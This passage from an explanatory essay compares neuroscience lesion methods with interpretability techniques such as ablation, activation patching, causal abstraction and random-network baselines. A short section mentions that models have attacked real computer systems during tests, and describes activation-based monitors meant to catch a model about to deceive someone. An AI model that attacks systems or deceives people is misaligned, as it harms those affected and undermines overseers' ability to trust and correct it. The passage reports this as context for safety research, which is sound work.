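pairs. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and so 10,296 pairs, which is manageable. But it has 487,344 groups of three heads, and its 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million pairs. In animals, even ten brain areas make 45 pairs, which would take 360 animals with eight in each group.

As a compromise, Mueller suggests removing the components already found and then testing the remaining components one at a time. This can reveal a backup that becomes active only when the main component is missing. It works less well for true overdetermination, because the first search may find neither of the two causes, leaving nothing to remove before the second search.

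A common rule is that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. In the earlier example with eight units, the smallest effect that the experimenter could reliably detect is therefore roughly 17 points with separate groups, 9 with the same animals tested twice and 4 with exact reruns. A lesion experiment with two groups of eight animals could easily miss a loss of 10 points, so giving the range of effects that the data allow would be more informative than reporting "no significant effect".

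For a single prompt, an exact rerun can detect any change larger than the rounding error, but only in the score the researcher chose. Slonina and colleagues describe animals that had to tell rising sounds from falling ones. Without the auditory cortex, they were severely impaired when both sounds covered the same range of frequencies. They were only mildly impaired when the ranges partly overlapped, because they could listen for the frequency at the start or end and ignore the direction.

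## Getting from a causal effect to what the part computes

An experimenter can have a perfect control and a large effect and still be wrong about what a part does. Jonas and Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect. Their simulation was accurate enough to run the console's original games.

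Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated processor and tried to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if the processor never drew its first frame. The simulation contains no randomness, so any difference from a normal run was caused by the disabled transistor.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
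| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specialised for the video game Donkey Kong because only that game needs it, though this is the usual logic of lesion studies. The chip is older than the game, and its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that all kinds of programs use.

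Suppose a certain transistor handles the carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth when the chip adds two numbers. If Donkey Kong's start-up code needs that carry to add 9 and 8, and the other two games don't need it before their first frame, disabling the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. The result is correct and would be the same on every rerun, but it depends on which sums the three games do while starting up. A fourth game might also need the transistor, and Space Invaders might need it a minute later.

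They disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on instead of removing it. A transistor that was already on whenever the start-up code used it would therefore seem unnecessary, so some of the 1,565 may be essential. A transistor stuck on also sends misleading signals to the rest of the chip, the problem Li and Janson call spoofing.

Jonas and Kording suggest several things that would have helped. If the processor had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, at every step, the transistors whose removal stopped it would have been the ones involved in adding. They also suggest better theories, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Finally, they suggest methods that search for hierarchy, since transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a larger arithmetic unit.

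Disabling bigger parts would have given tidier results, but they doubt that such results would amount to understanding. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. All the ones with display problems have a damaged video card, so she correctly concludes that the display needs the video card. A repairer could use that finding, but it doesn't explain how the card turns numbers into a picture.

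### Chips, brains and trained networks

In most respects a chip should be easier to study than a brain. It has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and unlike a brain it can't reorganise itself after damage. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect methods that fail on a chip to work on a brain, though they accept that a brain is not a processor.

This argument is weaker for lesions than for some of the other methods tried on the chip. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and nobody designed any part of it for one game. Brains do have areas that specialise in particular tasks, which is why H.M.'s operation could destroy his ability to form new memories but leave many other abilities intact. The chip shows that lesion results are hard to interpret when the parts don't correspond to the behaviours tested, but it can't show how often that happens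 in brains.

A trained network is as accessible and repeatable as the chip, but training shaped its components, so it has no labeled circuit diagram to check an explanation against. Networks also tend to tolerate damage better. About 44% of the chip's transistors were essential to all three games, while a language model can often partly make up for the loss of a whole attention layer.

Activation patching comes closer than ablation to the experiment that Jonas and Kording wanted, because whatever the two prompts share cancels out. A researcher could still make the Donkey Kong mistake by naming a head the "landmark head" because it matters when the Louvre replaces the Colosseum. The head might deal with landmarks, but it might also deal with proper nouns in general or with whatever word is in that position.

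### What a double dissociation was meant to prove

Many neuropsychologists have used double dissociations to rule out general effects of brain damage, and have also concluded from them that the mind has a separate module for each of the two tasks.

Bullinaria gives an example from reading in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every invented word, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which break the usual spelling rules. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. One natural explanation is that readers have one module that applies spelling rules and another that stores whole words. KT would have lost the stored words, and WB the rules.

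Two patients can also show opposite deficits just because one has more damage. Suppose two tasks depend on the same tissue, but performance on task A declines steadily with damage while performance on task B holds up for longer and then collapses. A patient with moderate damage might score 60% on A and 90% on B, and a patient with severe damage 30% on A and 5% on B. The first patient does worse on A than on B, and the second does worse on B than on A, even though both tasks depend on the same tissue. A convincing double dissociation requires each patient to outperform the other on one task, but here the first patient does better on both.

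### Double dissociations without separate modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced this more convincing pattern, a double dissociation, by damaging an artificial network. He was modelling patients such as CAV, who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and PW, who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

The network learned to read 40 words by converting each word's spelling to its meaning, and then the meaning to a pronunciation. It represented meaning as a set of features, using 98 units. A small group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with these meaning units and corrected meanings that were slightly wrong. Removing connections near the spelling input mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words.

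Plaut had not built a module for either kind of word. Both kinds used both sets of connections, but to different degrees, because concrete words had more features. If a few features of a concrete word were missing, the clean-up units could restore them from the many that remained. Abstract words had fewer features, so they depended more on an accurate signal from the spelling. Even so, as *Commentary on Thomas* points out, standard neuropsychological reasoning would have led to the conclusion that there were separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

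Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", since the two sets of connections do different jobs and the double dissociation correctly revealed that difference. That seems right, but the traditional inference is still wrong, because it would have named each part after the words that were lost. Calling the clean-up units a "concrete word module" would be the same mistake as calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor".

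Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with only one route and one mechanism that still seemed to show them, and attributes them to the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that, after random damage, the difference between a network's scores on two tasks is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 damaged networks, one or two would score at least 30 points worse on task A than on task B, and one or two would show the reverse. A researcher who reported only these cases would have a striking double dissociation. The same could happen with patients, because those with the clearest dissociations tend to become the best known.

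Small networks are especially prone to misleading double dissociations because a single unit can have a large effect. Bullinaria and Chater found that apparent double dissociations between regular and irregular items disappeared as they added units, leaving only a one-way dissociation in which irregular items were easier to lose. But a large network isn't a complete safeguard. Bullinaria later found that spreading damage across a large network without modules could produce a strong double dissociation when irregular items were common in training and regular ones were rare.

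Chater concludes that a double dissociation by itself can't reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. A double dissociation is still good evidence against a general impairment, provided the researcher didn't pick two extreme cases from a large group. It is much weaker evidence that either part's function is to perform the task that was impaired.

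### Language models with artificial aphasia

Two groups have recently damaged language models and compared the resulting errors with those of people with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) lesioned five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion weights. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights to zero in one matrix, in either the attention heads or the MLP of a single layer. The damaged models gave 112,426 responses to prompts adapted from a clinical battery.

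Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for symptoms of aphasia. It also checked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech transcripts. Of these texts, 1,000 came from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
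| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set of texts that language specialists had labelled by hand, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted one of the classical aphasia syndromes, but none of the 255 model texts did.

Some of this contrast may come from the method. The models always chose the most probable next word, which encourages repetition loops. Model size matters too, since damaging a single layer of a 7-billion-weight model caused no detectable symptoms. In the small models, MLP lesions led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention lesions led to relatively more problems with fluency and word sounds. This difference was consistent across model families but small.

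Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, are more optimistic about the likeness to human aphasia. They used a 13-billion-weight model that can also process pictures, and compared it with stroke patients:

1. They fitted equations that predict how much damage a patient has in each of 24 brain regions from the mix of errors the patient makes. They had 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.
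2. They damaged one layer of the model at a time by multiplying a random share of its weights by $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The model then took the same tests as the patients.
3. They put the model's mix of errors into the patients' equations to get a predicted brain lesion.
4. They compared this prediction with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with the averages for random groups of five.

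The patients with similar errors matched the prediction better than random patients did in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence conditions. The median increase in correlation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08.

This is weak evidence that the model resembles a brain, because the model contributes only a list of error rates. The equations came from these same patients, so if they work at all, even a made-up list, with 40% errors of meaning and 10% failures to respond, should produce a predicted lesion like those of patients who make such errors. A fairer control would replace the model's error rates with plausible ones from a random number generator.

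Fridriksson and colleagues maintain that the method does not guarantee a match. They acknowledge that one of their results, a link between errors of meaning and a particular pathway in the brain, may come from the patient data and not from the model. They also leave open whether the model's internal organisation resembles the brain's. As a next step, they propose a better test that would start from patients' errors and check whether patients with problems of meaning consistently match damage to the same layers. Two members of the group have stakes in companies with patents on the method. Brain lesions are also an imperfect standard, because strokes follow the arteries.

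In both studies, damage at different depths caused different errors. Errors of meaning peaked with damage to roughly layers 8 to 20 of the 40 in Fridriksson and colleagues' model, and several similar symptoms were concentrated in the first half of Roll and colleagues' models. The results differ for the earliest layers, which were fairly robust in the larger model but among the most vulnerable in the smaller ones. Neither set of results shows that a layer performs the function of a particular brain area, and Roll and colleagues explicitly reject that reading.

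### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, and the distinction applies to all these cases. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. For example, a transistor can be causally relevant to the game Donkey Kong while its causal role is to carry a digit.

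One recommended way to identify a part's role is to state the proposed operation in advance and work out what it predicts about where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change, and which will stay the same. The intervention is most informative when a rival proposal predicts a different result.

In an invented example, a small network adds two-digit numbers and has separate outputs for the tens digit and the units digit of the answer. For 27 + 15 it correctly gives 42. When a researcher ablates one component, the units digit stays correct, but the network can no longer decide between 3 and 4 for the tens digit. There are at least two possible explanations:

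- The component works out whether the units digits add up to ten or more, and so whether to carry a 1.
- The component only passes on the units digit of the second number, which is 5. A later component then works out the carry.

Ablation can't distinguish them, because the network loses the carry in both cases, but patching can if the researcher chooses the source sum carefully. The table gives the tens digit that the network should produce for 27 + 15 after each patch.

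| Source sum | Carry in the source | Second units digit in the source | Tens digit if the component holds the carry | Tens digit if it holds the units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 21 + 15 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 29 + 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Patching from 21 + 12 changes the answer under both explanations, so it adds little to the ablation. The sum 21 + 15 has the same second units digit as the original sum but no carry, so if patching from it lowers the tens digit to 3, the component can't merely be passing on that units digit. The sum 29 + 12 has the same carry but a different second units digit, so the predictions are reversed. The researcher would want to try both 21 + 15 and 29 + 12, because a patch that broke the network might give a 3 each time.

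Even if the results fit the carry explanation, the component might hold the whole sum of the units digits, which is 12 for 27 + 15, and a later component might check whether that sum is at least ten. In every row, this explanation predicts the same tens digit as the carry explanation. To test it, the researcher could compare the component's activations for 27 + 15 and 29 + 19, which both carry a 1 but whose units digits add up to 12 and 18. If the activations are identical, the component doesn't hold the sum of the units digits. If they differ, the researcher still has to find out whether any later component uses the difference.

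### Testing a whole algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of this kind of test. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and checks whether it is a faithful simplification of the network. The algorithm must give the same answers as the network and respond in the same way to interventions.

For the adding network, the algorithm might be:

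$$c = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the units digits add up to 10 or more}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \text{tens digit} = t_1 + t_2 + c,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the tens digits of the two numbers. (This version covers only sums below 100.) The test then goes as follows:

1. Choose the component that is supposed to hold $c$.
2. Choose a destination sum, such as 27 + 15, and a source sum, such as 21 + 15.
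3. In the algorithm, work out the destination sum using the value of $c$ from the source sum. This gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.
4. In the network, patch the chosen component from the source run into the destination run, and read off the tens digit.
5. Check whether the two results agree, then repeat with many other pairs.

The patch in step 4 is called an interchange intervention, and the share of pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Unlike in an ordinary patching experiment, the researcher has to predict the exact output for every pair, not just that the output will change.

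A score well above chance can still come from the wrong algorithm. Suppose the component really holds the second units digit, $b$, and the researcher tests the carry algorithm with random digits. The algorithm uses the first units digit from the source sum, while the network uses the one from the destination sum. Each produces a carry with probability $b/10$, independently of the other. Averaged over the ten possible values of $b$, they agree with probability

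$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=0}^{9}\left[\left(\frac{b}{10}\right)^2+\left(1-\frac{b}{10}\right)^2\right]=0.67.$$

A component with no effect would score about 50%, so the researcher might interpret 67% as partial support for the carry algorithm, even though the component does something else. The carry algorithm would score zero on pairs for which the two explanations disagree.

### When any algorithm fits

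In this example, one component holds the carry by itself, so the researcher can copy its whole activation. In a real network, the carry might be spread over hundreds of units that also hold other information. Researchers then need a map that converts the activations into separate variables and back. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the dispute over the subspace patching illusion, learns a linear map, in which each variable corresponds to a direction or set of directions.

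The theory doesn't require the map to be linear, which is a serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm.

The adding network shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer's activations are different for every pair of numbers. A complicated enough map could identify the pair from the activations and convert the numbers into Roman numerals. When the researcher changed one of the numerals, the map could replace the activations with those from another sum that has the required answer. The network would then appear to add in Roman numerals, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, even though the map converted the numbers and selected the activations that produced the required answer.

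Allowing only linear maps prevents this trick, but is justified only if networks store information as directions. If they sometimes don't, a linear map will miss a real variable, and a more flexible map may produce a false one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between accuracy and simplicity here.

Researchers can fit the map on some sums and test it on others, which would expose a map that had memorised the answers but not one that had learned to add. They can also apply the same analysis to a network with random weights, which has no algorithm to find. The objection is weaker when a researcher patches whole components, as in the carry example, because that method uses no learned map. For learned maps, a high score means little unless the researcher also reports how flexible the map was.

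### Giving up on complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of networks by breaking them down into components and describing how the components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team also has more urgent questions, such as why models have attacked real computer systems during tests. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less dependable way to catch bad behaviour. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic already uses them in monitors, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough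 to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes that change as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Some of this work can succeed without establishing any component's causal role. If a pattern of activations reliably appears before a model tries to deceive someone, a monitor can raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the pattern does. Investigating why the model did so requires more than this correlation, though it may not require an account of every neuron.

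Other researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. In one updated image network, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the older network that had discouraged the field. If this hypothesis is right, researchers will have much better candidates for what each neuron does, but they will still need interventions to test them. Jonas and Kording, for example, found five transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of them directly helped set it.

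## Testing against baselines and generalising beyond one network

Before trusting an analysis, a researcher can run it on a system that is known to lack the mechanism it is meant to detect. If it reports the mechanism there, its positive results on other systems are much weaker evidence.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They looked for voxels with a stronger signal during the photographs than during rest, using a threshold that each voxel had a 0.1% chance of passing by luck. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

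With that many tests, about eight false positives would be normal. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds. Such corrections were already standard in brain-imaging software, but many people did not use them. In a fuller version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used them.

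The salmon result was persuasive because a dead fish could not have been judging emotions. If the same 16 voxels had appeared active in a living volunteer, they could have been mistaken for a discovery.

### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of test. The closest equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has the usual architecture but has learned nothing. This is one example of a computational null, a network known to lack the mechanism the researcher is looking for. The paper collects reports of methods, including causal ones, that give plausible explanations of random networks. Exhaustive searches of small random networks have found many circuits that contradict one another, and the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues studied can match a random network to an algorithm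 it does not run.

Activation patching can mislead researchers about a random network even though the rerun is exact and the measured effects are correct. A random network still gives slightly different scores after "Colosseum" and "Louvre", so patching changes its output. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 0.02 points on the Colosseum prompt and trails by 0.01 on the Louvre prompt. A patch that moves the lead from −0.01 to 0.02 restores 100% of the difference, the same score as a perfect patch in a trained network. A researcher who saw only the percentage might wrongly conclude that the patched component stores the location of the Colosseum. Reporting the raw difference of 0.03 points next to the percentage would make this mistake much less likely.

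The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, shown here with invented patching examples:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A new sample of prompts picks out different heads | More prompts, error bars, correcting for the number of tests |
| Misspecification | No small circuit explains the behaviour well, but the researcher reports the best one | Reporting how much the circuit leaves unexplained |
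| Non-identifiability | Two different circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well | More varied interventions, or reporting both circuits |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Patching a head changes the answer, and the researcher says the head stores the fact | Computational nulls, or a narrower claim |

*The Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem because more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Its smallest example is another OR circuit, in which components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1. A circuit containing only one of them, whichever it is, always gives the right output. The two possible circuits are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one does not decide between them.

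Denoising can distinguish between these circuits. With an input of 0, setting A to 1 changes the network's output to 1, but the circuit containing only B omits A, so it wrongly predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try.

### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons* also proposes a statistical test:

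1. Analyse the trained network and record a score for how well the explanation fits.
2. Repeat the entire analysis on $B$ null networks.
3. Count how many of the null scores are at least as high as the real one. Call this number $k$.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 null networks matches the real score, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 null networks it can go as low as 0.0099.

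The paper tries the test on probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Presumably a random network passes on enough information about words such as "awful" for a probe to use. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat the probes on random networks.

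Another test asked whether probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160M represents their names. The null networks kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, but had random weights in the layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by the final layers the probes did clearly better on the trained network. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

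Probes only read activations, so these results don't show how many published patching results would fail the test. A researcher could easily check any one of them by comparing the largest effect of any head in the trained network, in points, with the largest effect in each of 20 random networks.

### Which null answers which question

A network with entirely random weights is an easy standard to beat. Other nulls remove less, and so test something more specific:

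| Null | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Trained word embeddings, random layers | Did the layers compute this, or was it already in the words? |
| Random weights in one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on these particular neurons? |
| Partly trained network | Had the model learned this by then? |
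| Shuffled labels | Could the analysis have fitted any labels? |
| Other components, matched in number and type | Are the chosen components special? |

None of these baselines requires training a new network, and several need only a forward pass. Neuroscientists can shuffle labels and use sham operations, but they can't randomise the connections in a mouse's brain while keeping everything else about the mouse the same. Even the dead salmon was a poor match for a living fish, because it had no heartbeat or breathing to add patterns to the scan.

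Matched components are the most common control in patching and ablation studies, but they can be too weak a test. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the heads and MLPs that mattered across many prompts reduced accuracy more than ablating random components of the same number and type. Li and Subramani also tested each task after ablating the circuits they had found for the other tasks. With one common search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, and with a second method by 5.4 points more. The circuits shared most of their MLPs. The random control had shown that these components were important, but not that they were specific to one task.

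Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. But typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one prompt also mattered for at least half of the task's prompts.

A single random draw can also be unrepresentative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated its random control with eight more draws. In one model the original draw was typical, but in Pythia 1B the results varied so much that the original effect was mostly luck. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever the control has a large or unexpected effect. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used a stricter standard, comparing ablation of its circuit with ablation of the most damaging of 100 random alternatives. Ablating the circuit did more damage in every model.

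### Testing a thousand components

If a researcher tests 1,000 components that have no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 components will seem to matter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each component becomes 0.005%. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses more real effects. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the components that pass.

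With exact reruns, it's less obvious what a false positive would be. If patching a head lowers the lead of "Rome" by an average of 0.3 points over 100 prompts, no statistical correction could change that result. False positives become possible when the researcher generalises beyond the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues limit patching claims to those prompts.

Suppose a component raises the lead on some prompts and lowers it on others, with an average effect of exactly zero over all possible prompts and a standard deviation of 1 point. In a sample of 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.1, so the measured average has a 5% chance of being more than about 0.2 points from zero. Among 1,000 such components, about 50 would exceed that threshold, and the largest effect would typically be more than 0.3 points. These measurements would all be correct for the sample, but repeating the test on another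 100 prompts would yield a mostly different set of about 50 components.

The easiest remedy is to choose the components using half of the prompts and measure their effects on the other half. A Bonferroni correction would instead raise the threshold in this example from about 0.2 to 0.4 points. Keeping the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect would then take about three times as many prompts. Increasing the sample that much is usually feasible in a network but very rarely in mice.

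With enough prompts, nearly every component will have a statistically significant effect, because few components in a real network have an average effect of exactly zero. It's more useful to test whether an effect exceeds some size that matters, such as the largest effect found in random networks.

### A thousand prompts and one network

Running a thousand prompts through one network is like running a thousand trials with one mouse. The trials can reveal a lot about that mouse, but not how much mice differ. The mistake of treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units is called pseudoreplication.

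Suppose the effect of silencing a brain area differs between mice with a standard deviation of 4 points, and repeated measurements of the effect in one mouse have a standard deviation of 12. With $m$ mice and $t$ measurements on each, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{m}+\frac{12^2}{mt}}.$$

Five mice with 200 measurements each give a standard error of 1.8. Treating the 1,000 measurements as independent would give 0.4, which is far too small. Doubling the measurements per mouse barely reduces the error, because nearly all of it comes from differences between mice. Using ten mice with 100 measurements each reduces it to 1.3 for the same amount of testing.

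Neuroscientists can avoid the mistake by averaging each animal's trials and analysing only the averages, so that five mice count as five data points. Many now use mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between animals and the variation between trials separately. These models use the data more efficiently when some animals complete more trials than others.

With a single network, $m$ is 1, and testing more prompts can't show how much networks differ. This limits claims about how language models in general recall facts, but not claims about that particular model, since it is then the whole population. Hardly anyone wants to know about one particular mouse, but a single language model can be worth studying for its own sake because millions of people may use it.

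Prompts can have the same problem. Inserting a thousand landmarks into "The … is in" samples many landmarks but only one phrasing.

The patient H.M. got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having practised. His case is enough to refute the idea that people have to remember practising in order to improve, but it can't establish how common such learning is or whether the same tissue matters equally in everyone. Similarly, an experiment on one network can prove that subspace patching can mislead, but not how often it does.

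### Rewording the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names, one prompt at a time. They found that a connection's effect can vary widely even among very similar prompts. They conclude that a circuit is a statistical estimate, and that researchers should repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how much the circuit changes.

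Testing a circuit on new wording can matter more than testing it on new examples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. A researcher who averaged over all the prompts would have found one circuit and missed the division.

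Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found with one version of a task still reproduced the model's behaviour on another version, such as one with three people instead of two. They compared 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs, the circuit from each version worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In one task, the model read which object was in which box and then had to name the object in a particular box. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit fully matches the model, a circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

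Using varied prompts doesn't guarantee that a circuit is general. Rai and colleagues mixed the box problems with arithmetic and found a single circuit that scored well on both, but it was mostly a combination of the circuits for the separate tasks. Each of those had failed on the other task's problems.

Other results are more reassuring. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions for rating tasks. In one case, 74.9% of all the connections in the circuits from before and after the rewording appeared in both. By the same measure, circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than a new sample did, which the 74.9% alone could not have shown. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found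 that prompts giving examples of a task and prompts giving instructions shared, on average, 73% of one kind of head.

A head shared between prompts may still work differently in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that one of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads has the same general role whichever name comes first, but responds to quite different input signals in the two cases.

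These percentages are hard to compare between papers because they depend so much on the search method. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for the same task, the circuits overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, pairs of circuits that worked in both directions overlapped no more than pairs that worked in only one. Testing a circuit on new prompts is more informative than counting the parts it shares with another circuit.

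### Retraining the network

Researchers have to train several networks to learn how much they differ. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 26 architectures, changing only the random seed between copies of each. They made 50 copies of each small model, with two to eight layers, and five of each model the size of GPT-2 Small.

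Head 3 in one copy of a model has no special relation to head 3 in another, so the researchers matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. They measured similarity by comparing how the heads distributed their attention over 100 prompts, where a score of 1 meant a perfect match. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. The residual stream was more stable than the heads.

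This is a problem for claims about individual heads, particularly because the unstable heads in deeper layers tended to have more influence than others in the same layer. But Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns, not patching results. Two heads with different patterns might do the same job, and two with similar patterns might pass on different information. Patching the matched heads in all 50 copies would be a more direct test. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made the heads considerably more stable.

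Some studies of "stability across seeds" retrain the interpretability tool but not the network being studied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which learn to break a network's activations into features, often recover fewer than half of the same features when retrained with a new seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a random network could score well on a standard test of interpretability but did not recur across seeds. Checking whether features recur is therefore a useful extra test of the tool, but it does not show how a retrained network would differ.

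Explanations may generalise better when they don't name specific components. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. If so, it may be true of many networks that a late head copies the name that appears only once, even if that head is head 9 in layer 9 in only one of them. Neuroscientists similarly expect to find the same areas and cell types in another mouse, but not the same neuron.

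### Putting bounds on a causal claim

Asiaee's method for calculating error bars, certified interventional fidelity, requires a researcher to say what population a claim covers. The researcher specifies a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$ and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The claim is then about the average

$$\theta = E_{X\sim\mathcal{D},\,I\sim\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

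After $n$ random tests, the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution of scores. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 0.030 either way.

This formula assumes that the researcher fixed $n$ in advance. Someone who checks after every test and stops when the result looks good is more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee therefore divides the 5% risk of error, $\delta$, among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. The total risk then stays within 5% however long the experiment runs. This correction raises the margin after 2,000 tests to 0.070, the cautious figure for the 13 heads in GPT-2 Small. Correcting for 1,000 components as well would raise it only to 0.081, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the risk.

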